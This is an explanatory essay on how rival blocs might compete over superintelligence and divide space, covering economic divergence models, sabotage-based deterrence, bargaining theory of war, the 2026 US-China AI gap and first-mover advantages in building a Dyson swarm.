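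These shares depend heavily on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The value of a was equally likely to fall anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs included self-reinforcing AI progress. Of those, 1,942 (78%) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5%) of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress a one in ten chance, and accepted the other assumptions, would put the risk of a hundredfold gap at about 13% instead of half.

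The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Sytsma found no data on either and let both vary from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, whereas ab never exceeds 0.108 in runs without self-reinforcing progress. Smaller values for β and ρ would be just as reasonable, and the lead would fade in many more runs.

Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times richer. The stronger one, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more infrastructure. In its most forceful form, it prevented 93% of the hundredfold gaps that arose without self-reinforcing AI progress, but only 12% of those that arose with it. A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented 19% and 1%, respectively. Acting earlier helped, but forceful denial still prevented only about a quarter of the gaps in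 the self-reinforcing cases. A follower could carry out such a policy only if it had some leverage over the leader's supply chains.

### How a laggard could stop a leader

A state that can't keep up economically may still be able to sabotage its rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. It describes MAIM as the default, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and no great power would sit by while a rival gained control over it.

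The attacker would start with covert sabotage and move on, if necessary, to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help.

Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence, so the victim doesn't need to know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They point out that the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that most AI companies have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the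 supply of the best chips for months or years.

Critics doubt that a government could tell when to strike. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably. MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could keep advancing without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because the threat isn't credible until inspections reveal what a rival is doing.

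The other main doubt is whether sabotage would achieve enough. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model and switch off machines before an attack spreads. In the war games that MIRI describes, America and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state has little reason to give in, since it loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival wreck it.

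Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections rivals would have months or years to respond to a recursion, and that vague threats can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They also say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because it would slow a bid for dominance and make the riskiest methods less attractive.

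Slowing the leader might be enough to bring about a division of space, because the laggard only has to remain strong enough to bargain, not stop superintelligence forever. In Davidson's equation, sabotage that cut the larger bloc's k by a third would cancel its 60-to-40 advantage. But the leader can use sabotage too, as America does in *AI 2027*, and probably has better tools.

American analysts are already considering such measures. The Washington research institute CNAS (2026) recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks). It also recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. This is some evidence against critics who doubt that governments would have the foresight to threaten sabotage.

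### Why racing might lead to war

Calls for America to race to build superintelligence assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that other governments know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions but argue that, if they are true, China and Russia have reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival, particularly if it could disable their nuclear forces. Those states might prefer a limited attack on data centres or chip factories to permanent inferiority, and such an attack could escalate.

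A state could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't see what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought they might win themselves. But the case for racing assumes that rivals do see the stakes, and the project is probably too large to keep secret. If the race is close enough for rivals to think they might win, America can't count on winning it. The winner would still have to keep control of its AI and survive the concentration of power at home.

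Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Each side most wants both to hold back, and races only because it fears that the other will. Reliable inspections could therefore end the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side is better off racing whatever the other does, and inspections help only if they come with penalties. A study reported in RAND's newsletter finds that the race could be a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who expect victory to bring war or an AI that nobody controls should prefer restraint, but a leader who expects to win safely may not.

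Other RAND researchers propose ways to reduce the temptation to strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute much of the danger to the belief that whoever develops AGI first will keep an overwhelming advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. However, a resilient leader would be harder to sabotage, so the trailing state would also have to trust the leader's restraint.

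### The gap in late 2026

American AI models are ahead of Chinese ones, but estimates of the gap vary. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%.

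By December the gap looked much larger. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?"), reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with a score of 65. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks 12th. Part of the change comes from a late October revision of the index, which added harder reasoning, scientific research and realistic software engineering. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. Qi thinks the new version is a better guide to what matters, which is whether a model can do difficult work by itself for long periods.

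Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind American ones, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed cites American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). Qi also suspects that American models have begun to speed up their own improvement.

The gap in computing power is much clearer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and that its share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. It estimates that China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker (reported in Ho, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, "US holds over 70% of global AI computing power, widening its lead over China"). These figures are close to those in *AI 2027*. *What Huawei's Horinger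 data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A ratio of 72 to 10 is about sevenfold, which is roughly the largest hardware lead a head start can create by itself in Sytsma's model, if the advantage stays at its maximum for two full years. The model assumes that hardware leads shrink unless the leader reinvests, and America's share has been growing. But Sytsma's results depend far more on whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress than on the size of the early lead, and the distribution of chips can't show whether it does.

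The figures also don't show that America has passed Davidson's threshold, which concerns output of every kind. The United States has most of the computing power but only about a quarter of world output, and using AI to build robots and power plants would take industrial capacity. The restrictions on chips and distillation resemble the effort he thinks a leader would have to make, but so far they have left China's best models only months behind.

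How much a nine-month gap matters depends on how fast research moves. If AI made research 100 times faster and the gap stayed nine months long, it would equal 75 years of progress at the present pace. China could speed up too, which might shrink the gap, but with a seventh of the computing power it would have fewer AI researchers running at once.

Computing power is also less exposed to sabotage than the size of the largest data centres suggests. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 giant data centres are running or under construction, three of the largest in China. They account for about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. Destroying all of them would badly disrupt the training of new models but leave nearly three quarters of the world's total intact.

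## How relative power would set each side's share

If neither bloc can outgrow or disable the other, they still have to settle how much each will get. Political scientists have long studied a similar problem, because states on Earth also bargain knowing they could fight instead. Their theory consists of simple models illustrated with past wars. They didn't develop it with space in mind, and applying it there means assuming that superintelligent blocs would weigh their chances of winning a war and the losses from fighting it much as the states in the models do.

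### The deals that beat war

War is wasteful, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever outcome the fighting would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments fight anyway, and began with a model of the deals they could make instead.

States A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. On average, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A would rather take any share above p − cA than fight, and B would rather let A have any share below p + cB than fight. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both prefer to war:

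p − cA < A's share < p + cB

Suppose A would have a 70% chance of winning all the resources in a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the resources by fighting. A could then expect 60% from war and B 20%, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 60% and 80%. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, the two could disagree about who should own 4 billion of them and still have good reason not to fight.

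The model assumes that the sides can divide the prize finely, which is easier with billions of galaxies than with a throne or a holy city. Even an indivisible prize need not cause a war. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, which would give each the same chance of winning without the destruction. The hard part is getting the loser to accept the result. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery.

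### Choosing one deal from the range

If A could make a single final offer and knew B's costs, it would demand 0.8, the most B would accept. If B could make the final offer, A would get 0.6. When neither side can make a final offer, the usual prediction comes from the mathematician John Nash.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) sets out conditions that a bargain between rational and equally skilled negotiators should meet. The negotiators don't pass up a deal that would make both better off. If their positions are identical, they get equal results. The outcome doesn't change if options they wouldn't have chosen are removed, or if either side's satisfaction is measured on a different scale. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If both sides value the prize in proportion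 to its size, they gain equally.

In the example, war is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, so peace saves 0.2. Each side gets half of that, which makes the split 70–30 and matches A's chance of winning. It matches only because war costs both sides the same. In general,

A's share = p + (cB − cA)/2

If war cost A 0.3 and B 0.1, A would get only 60%, because it would have more to lose from fighting.

War might also destroy part of the prize, whoever wins. If it destroys a fraction f, fighting is worth p(1 − f) to A and (1 − p)(1 − f) to B. The bargaining range is then f wide, and Nash's rule gives A a share of p(1 − f) + f/2. With p at 0.7, A gets 68% if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, 60% if half, and 50% if all of it. Relative strength matters less as war becomes more destructive, because winning is worth less.

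Attitudes to risk also affect the split. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff between 0 and 1, which the country wants to be high. If each side's satisfaction rises in proportion to what it gets, they settle on 1/2. If the country's satisfaction rises only with the square root of the tariff, so that the first gains matter most to it, they settle on 1/3. In this second case the country is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average, and it accepts less to avoid ending up with nothing.

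The same happens when the alternative is war. Suppose war costs nothing, A has a 70% chance of winning, and A's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share. A would accept a guaranteed 49% rather than fight, and Nash's rule gives it about 59%. A government content with a few galaxies is in A's position, and an AI that wants as many as possible is in B's.

Risk aversion can also help a negotiator if the deal is a gamble. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that the risk-averse side may then get better terms, because the other side has to compensate it for the risk. A treaty dividing galaxies would be such a gamble if the treaty might collapse in a thousand years. However, their result covers negotiations in which the outcome of failure is certain, so it may not apply when failure could lead to a war.

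*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases in which the two sides can threaten each other. By the formula above, if A found a way to raise B's costs of war by 0.2 while raising its own by 0.04, A's share would rise by 8 percentage points. Both blocs would therefore have reason to develop ways of hurting each other that they hoped never to use. Such a threat works only if the other side believes it, and it is hard to believe if carrying it out would wreck things that both sides want.

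### Borders without landmarks

People who have many acceptable deals to choose from often settle on a focal point, which is a deal that stands out, such as a border along a river or an equal split. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that AIs and humans might struggle to limit a war because they would lack focal points. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but an AI may not have any cities or civilians to spare.

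The United States and China would still have cities and civilians on Earth, so much of this argument doesn't apply to them. They would instead have trouble drawing borders in space. On the largest scales the universe looks much the same in every direction, so any flat plane through the Earth would split the reachable galaxies almost evenly, and no plane is more obvious than the rest. A 70–30 border would be even less obvious.

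The stronger bloc might refuse an equal split, even though it is an obvious focal point. If that bloc had a 70% chance of winning a war, it would accept half only if war would destroy at least 29% of the resources at stake. The AIs in *AI 2027* avoid this problem by calculating their shares. That could work, since a formula can also be a focal point, but they would have to agree on its inputs.

### Disagreement about who would win

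The most important of those numbers is each side's chance of winning. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, B puts A's chance at 0.5, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the resources by fighting. A demands at least 0.7 of the resources and B offers at most 0.6, so they cannot agree on a deal. With these losses, no deal is possible whenever A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than 0.2.

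Fearon argues that disagreement about relative power can't by itself explain war between rational states, because they could share what they know and arrive at the same estimate. But each has reason to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it to protect its war plans.

In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved. It preferred a compromise, but it couldn't persuade Russia just by saying it was strong, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

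AI could make this kind of error more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that tests of them are imprecise. One side might also enter a crisis unaware that the other had already hacked its systems. Both sides could then expect to win.

AI might also help. Rendall and colleagues suggest it could monitor arms agreements and make fewer errors of judgement than human leaders. Fearon's historical evidence partly supports the idea about judgement. If secrets were the main cause of these disagreements, a leader who saw an enemy stand firm should conclude that the enemy was stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way, and suspected that human difficulty with complex problems might matter more than secrecy.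 Superintelligent advisers on both sides might handle such problems better.

### What war costs a party that wants galaxies

Fearon measures the losses from war relative to the value of the prize, so the same war can be a large loss for one party and a small one for another. A government that cares mainly about its living citizens would consider the loss of its cities enormous, while a party that values galaxies in proportion to their number would consider the same loss tiny compared with the galaxies at stake.

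Such a party would lose one galaxy out of 20 billion if it lost the entire Milky Way, and about 300 more if a war delayed settlement by a century. If both blocs thought like this, the bargaining range would be only as wide as the loss from war, as the table shows.

| Effect of the war | Fraction of the prize lost | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Delays settlement by a century | 0.0000015% | 300 galaxies |
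| Has a 1% chance of ending civilisation | 1% | 200 million galaxies |
| Has a 10% chance of ending civilisation | 10% | 2 billion galaxies |

In the first case, if the blocs disagreed about the odds of victory by two millionths of a percentage point, no deal would be acceptable to both, and nobody could forecast a war that precisely. In the third case, they could disagree by 11 percentage points and still find a deal. A war that risks destroying everything therefore leaves more room for agreement than one that would only devastate the Earth. Which risk matters also depends on who is bargaining. An AI that cares nothing for people would count human extinction as a loss only if it might be destroyed too.

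If only one side expects little harm from war, both sides still prefer some divisions to fighting, but that side gets better terms. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning, and war would do A harm equal to losing 30% of the resources but would do B no harm. Both sides would then prefer any share for A between 40% and 70% to war, and Nash's rule gives A 55%.

Peace also uses up resources if the blocs have to stay armed to deter each other. Powell shows that when both sides are very patient, at least one will prefer war if fighting would consume less than the arms that keep the peace. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In space, spending a millionth of all resources on deterrence would use up the equivalent of 20,000 galaxies, far more than the 300 lost to a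 century's delay. Two blocs that wanted only galaxies might therefore prefer a war to a permanent armed peace, unless the war risked ending civilisation.

The range also shrinks if each bloc wants the other to do badly. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources. If each bloc cares only about its own share, both prefer a deal that gives A between 56% and 76% to war. If each also counts half of the other's share as a loss, the range narrows to between about 63% and 69%. If each minds the other's gains as much as it values its own, the range disappears, because the damage war does to one side benefits the other. Such extreme spite seems unlikely, but fear could have a similar effect, since a bloc that expects its rival to turn galaxies into weapons would want the rival to own fewer of them.

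### Why a rising bloc can't buy off a declining one

States sometimes fight even when they agree about the odds. Powell cites Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Many such wars involve a commitment problem, in which the sides can't make a deal because one of them can't bind itself to honor it after growing stronger. The weakening side may then start a preventive war, fighting now to avoid a worse position later.

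In Fearon's model of preventive war, states A and B contest a prize that yields benefits worth 1 each period. A makes all the demands, and B can only accept or fight. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period and rises to p₂ from the second period on. Whoever wins a war keeps all the benefits from then on. Both sides discount the future by a factor δ per period. If δ is 0.99, next period's benefits count for 99% as much as this period's, and the whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 100 times one period's benefits.

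Once A is stronger, it will demand p₂ + cB(1 − δ) in every period, which is the most that B will accept without fighting. B can foresee this. If it fights in the first period, it can expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − cB

If it accepts peace, the best it can hope for is all of the first period's benefits, followed by whatever A leaves it in later periods:

1 + δ(1 − p₂ − cB(1 − δ))/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and simplifying shows that B does better to fight when

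δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)²

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1. So if both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, even a modest rise in A's power is enough to cause war.

Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.9, δ is 0.99, and war would cost B five periods of benefits. The left-hand side is 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.291, and the right-hand side is 0.0005. Fighting now is worth 40 − 5 = 35 periods of benefits to B, compared with about 6 for peace. The formula no longer applies if war costs B more than 10 periods, because A would then demand everything. Even then, B would prefer to fight unless war cost it more than 39 periods, or 39% of the value of the entire future.

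A can't solve this by giving B more now, because the most it can hand over in the first period is that period's benefits, worth 1, while B stands to lose about 29 by waiting. In a division of space the imbalance would be far greater, since almost everything of value lies in the future. If the United States gave China everything it produces this year, that would still be trivial compared with billions of galaxies. A promise to share the galaxies later would be enough to make up B's loss, but B has no reason to believe that A will keep it.

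B may attack even if it is sure that A will never attack, because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime. A would also like to avoid war, and would promise moderate terms if it could make the promise binding.

Powell's more general condition is that bargaining fails when the shift in what one side could secure by force is larger than what peace would save. Fearon's model treats the damage from war as a single loss, which becomes negligible next to a very long future. But a war that risks extinction destroys, in expectation, a fraction of all future benefits, so what peace would save grows with the future and never becomes negligible.

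How well such a war deters B depends on which side keeps what peace saves. In Powell's version of the model, B keeps it because the declining side makes the later offers. With the same rise by A from 0.6 to 0.9, B attacks only if war would destroy less than about 23% of the future's value. If A made the offers and kept the savings, B would attack unless war would destroy at least about 97%.

Historians disagree about how often preventive motives lead states to war. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and cites Jack Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that this fear made them much more willing to risk war.

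In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether the United States, if it led in AI, could credibly promise not to threaten its rivals' survival. Penalties for breaking the promise that seem large today might look trivial once AI had made the country vastly richer and more powerful. Its leaders or their aims might also change. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained from it.

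Uncertainty makes a preventive war less attractive. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt that AI can give any country such an advantage, that America will get it, or that America would use it against them. They may also expect to catch up. Suppose B thinks A's probability of winning has a 20% chance of rising from 0.6 to 0.9 and will otherwise stay the same. The expected rise is 6 percentage points. If war would destroy a tenth of the future and B makes the later offers, B would tolerate a rise of about 11 points, so it would wait.

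A rising state can also give up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, to remove the rivals' reason for a preventive attack. A bloc with a lead in AI could share chips or slow its own progress. Unlike a gift of this year's output, such concessions affect what the other side can demand later.

Conceding something that strengthens the other side is risky because that side can use its new strength to demand more. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it believed Stalin would do this. Fearon later found that such concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the odds of victory only slightly. Powell adds that a sudden jump in the odds, such as when one side gains a mountain pass, can make war unavoidable. By this reasoning, blocs should hand over anything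 of military value in small steps.

### Whether higher stakes make war likelier

The bargaining model only partly supports the expectation that each bloc would strike first for fear of losing the whole future. If the prize and the costs of war both become a thousand times larger, the range of acceptable shares stays the same. The range narrows if the prize grows and the costs don't, as when two parties that want only galaxies consider a war confined to Earth. For a risk-averse government, though, the fear of losing everything is a reason to accept a deal.

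Rapid change may be the greater danger. Faster progress in AI produces larger shifts in power before the blocs can reach a settlement, and may also reward striking first. For example, suppose A would win with probability 0.8 if it attacked first and 0.5 if B did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the resources by fighting. A would attack if it were offered less than 0.7 of the resources, and B would attack if A's share were more than 0.6, so no peaceful division is stable even though both sides know the odds. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars on their own, and thinks they more often make other disputes harder to settle.

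Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which countries that were falling behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since the players risked nothing and the designers chose the rules. Patell and Guest cite analysts whose estimates of the chance of a preventive war over AI range from low to high. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

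### Whether shares follow power

Some writers expect the balance of hard power at the time of settlement to decide each side's share, as it does in the *AI 2027* bargain. In the models, power matters a great deal, but other factors also affect the split. When A had a 70% chance of winning, its share in the examples above ranged from 50% to 80%, depending on the losses war would cause, attitudes to risk and who could make the final offer.

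A ruler's interests can also differ from those of the bloc. Powell shows that a leader may choose war if victory would help them stay in power. Suppose A's ruler has a 50% chance of keeping power after a negotiated deal and an 80% chance after a victory, and gets nothing after losing power. A has a 70% chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. The ruler would need at least about 90% of the prize to prefer peace, but B would offer at most 76%.

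A bloc with almost no chance of winning might still get a sizeable share if it could do enough damage. If B had a 1% chance of winning but a war carried a 10% chance of ending civilisation, Nash's rule would give B about 6% of the prize, or 1.2 billion galaxies. Without that danger, its share would be close to 1%. The value of nuclear weapons to a lagging state therefore depends on whether superintelligence could neutralise them. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a perfect missile defence. They also report that Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

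Each side's share also depends on when the blocs settle. If A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 60% to 90% and the blocs can sign a permanent deal today, B can hold out for about 40%, because it can still attack. A would accept, since refusing might start a war that it has a 40% chance of losing. If the blocs can't make a permanent deal and B doesn't attack, B will end up with about 10%. A permanent settlement would therefore reflect the balance of power while the declining bloc could still fight. The rising bloc gains by drawing out the talks, so the declining bloc has to decide how long it can risk letting them continue.

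## Claiming the energy and materials of the solar system

Blocs could divide space without signing an agreement. Nobody owns the Sun's output or the metal in Mercury and the asteroids, so the first bloc able to use them could start doing so. Davidson's essay on growth makes a second argument about this, which matters most for a bloc whose lead would otherwise fade.

### From a lead on Earth to a share of space

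A country can make a temporary economic lead permanent by claiming space resources before its rivals catch up, even if it claims only in proportion to the size of its economy, as Davidson points out in the Forethought essay. Suppose America reaches superintelligence first and for a while produces 90% of the world's output. Its rivals would normally catch up once American technology reached its limits. But if America starts claiming the solar system while it is still far ahead, and every country takes new resources in proportion to its economy, America gets 90% of them. When the others later match its technology, they have only a tenth of the energy and materials to use it on, so America's share of output stays at 90%.

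The other possibility is a winner-takes-all outcome, in which a bloc with 60% of world output might end up with more than 99% of the solar system's energy. What its rivals still owned on Earth would matter little by comparison. Davidson leaves open whether this would happen. Rivals who saw it coming would have a strong reason to resist, which makes a proportional split more likely. But they might not resist if the leader could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty, and the first mover might have advantages that its rivals couldn't overcome.

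A bloc whose lead is about to fade wants to claim space when its lead is greatest, while its rivals want to delay any division until they have caught up. The rising bloc in Fearon's model likewise gains by waiting.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for collecting the Sun's output is to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, as Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) proposed in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to show how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies, and estimated that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes at every galaxy within reach.

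Solar panels on Mercury would power machines that throw rock into space. Factories in orbit would turn the rock into collectors, which would beam power back to the planet so that the machines could throw more. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would make an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, which is more than the collectors need. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that

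- the project begins with one square kilometre of panels;
- collectors deliver a third of the energy that falls on them;
- a tenth of the delivered energy goes into lifting material, and processing and waste take the rest;
- half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors;
- each load of material takes five years to become working collectors in the right orbit.

On these assumptions, the machines would take 31 years and 85 days to dismantle Mercury, and they would remove most of the planet in the last four years. The final collectors would start operating about five years after that.

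The swarm doubles about every eight months, since growing from one square kilometre of collector to the full 42 quadrillion in 36 years takes 55 doublings. People who cite the plan sometimes mistake the five-year delay for the doubling time. In one year, a square kilometre of collector supplies enough energy to launch the material for about 130 more.

Armstrong and Sandberg call this exploratory engineering, the search for designs that known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They think a major government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury today, at great cost. Full automation is still missing. They expect it at some point in the next few millennia, but don't try to predict when the 31 years would start.

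Waste heat would severely limit how fast machines could dismantle Mercury. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the pseudonymous blogger thequantummilkman calculates that if the Sun's whole output went to Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin, so the machines could work only as fast as the planet could radiate heat away. If half of the energy went into lifting material, a more generous assumption than the original tenth, and the surface stayed below 2,000 kelvin to keep the ground from melting, the job would take about 850 years. Machines that could work at 4,000 kelvin would still need about 50 years.

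The objection is much weaker for a bloc that wants only to get ahead of its rival. At 2,000 kelvin and with the same efficiency, lifting a thousandth of Mercury would take less than two years. A thousandth of a full swarm would supply nearly 700,000 times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Asteroids could supply that much material too. The asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, enough for about 0.7% of a swarm at the same thickness, or more with thinner collectors. Asteroids have weak gravity and radiate heat easily because they are small and scattered. But sunlight in the belt is only about a hundredth as strong as at Mercury, so a bloc might start more slowly there.

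### What a head start is worth

One researcher on space governance places the competition over the swarm second among three stages in a contest for the long-run future. In the first stage, blocs compete for the Earth's resources with AI and self-replicating machines. If no bloc wins, they compete for the Sun's energy in the second stage, and if no bloc wins that, for other stars in the third. The researcher guesses that the first stage determines about 70% of the long-run future, the second about 30%, and the third almost nothing, because a bloc that controlled the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving the solar system.

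The researcher expects work on a swarm to begin between 2035 and 2060 and to take 20 to 60 years, but calls these estimates a subjective opinion. They are based partly on an unpublished reworking of the Mercury plan. The researcher also claims that a thousandth of a swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as the Earth. If "the Earth" means the sunlight that reaches it, this figure is a thousand times too high, because generating that much energy would take a complete swarm at one-third efficiency.

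The claimed first-mover advantage doesn't depend on this figure. If two blocs start with the same equipment, both double it every *d* years, and one begins *h* years earlier, the early bloc has

2^(h/d)

times as much as the other for as long as both keep growing. In the researcher's model, the first bloc has about five times as much energy as the second after 36 years. With a doubling every eight months, that corresponds to a head start of about 19 months.

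A reader replied that growth could be much faster than in the Mercury plan. Mercury's mass is roughly 10²³ kilograms, so a colony that started with 10⁹ kilograms of equipment would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴ to match it. That takes about 47 doublings, or less than four years at one doubling a month. The reader ignored waste heat, which would slow the last part of the job on Mercury but might matter less on cold asteroids.

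| Doubling time | Lead from a one-year head start | Early bloc's share when the material runs out | Time to grow from 10⁹ to 10²³ kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 53% | 233 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 74% | 31 years |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% | 3.9 years |

The researcher accepted that machines built after superintelligence might make collectors in days or weeks. But they could still be slowed by a shortage of inputs such as the rare materials in onboard computers or the argon that some spacecraft engines use.

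The formula can also show which of Davidson's two cases would apply. If blocs with 60% and 40% of world output start at the same time, with equipment in the same proportions, they end up with 60% and 40% of the solar system. If the larger bloc starts six doublings earlier, it ends up with about 99%. Six doublings take four years at the slower of these two speeds (eight months per doubling) and half a year at the faster.

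A latecomer can catch up by starting with more equipment. In the researcher's example, a project that cost $500 million to begin would have grown about 80-fold after four years, so a rival that noticed it then would have to spend $40 billion to match it. A great power could afford that. Brookings' *Artemis II and the rapid rise of a global space economy* (2026) reports that the Trump administration allocated the same amount to the Space Force. But building and launching that much equipment might take too long, and after eight years at the same rate of growth, catching up would cost over $3 trillion.

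### Shutting a rival out

A bloc might also stop its rival from growing at all, for example by building collectors closer to the Sun that leave the rival's in shadow. At half the distance from the Sun, blocking the same light takes a quarter of the material. The rival could respond by moving closer still, and this could continue until one side's collectors could not withstand the heat. A flat black sheet of iron would melt at about a twelfth of Mercury's distance from the Sun, where blocking all the light takes less than 1% as much material as it would at Mercury's distance.

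Shading makes it less likely that two blocs could share the Sun peacefully. It also favours the bloc with the most heat-resistant design, so a latecomer with better materials could block sunlight from reaching an older and much larger swarm.

Blocking launches from Earth would be more direct. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note by Fin Moorhouse, examines whether a bloc could do this by filling low orbits with debris. The expected number of fatal collisions for a rocket on its way out is

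E = nσvT

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the speed of the fragments relative to it, and T is the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e^(−E). A rocket crosses the crowded orbits in about eight minutes, so at present E is around 5 in 10 million, or one loss in two million launches. Moorhouse also considers an accidental chain reaction in which satellites break one another up. Under very pessimistic assumptions, E rises to 0.25 and 78% of rockets still get through.

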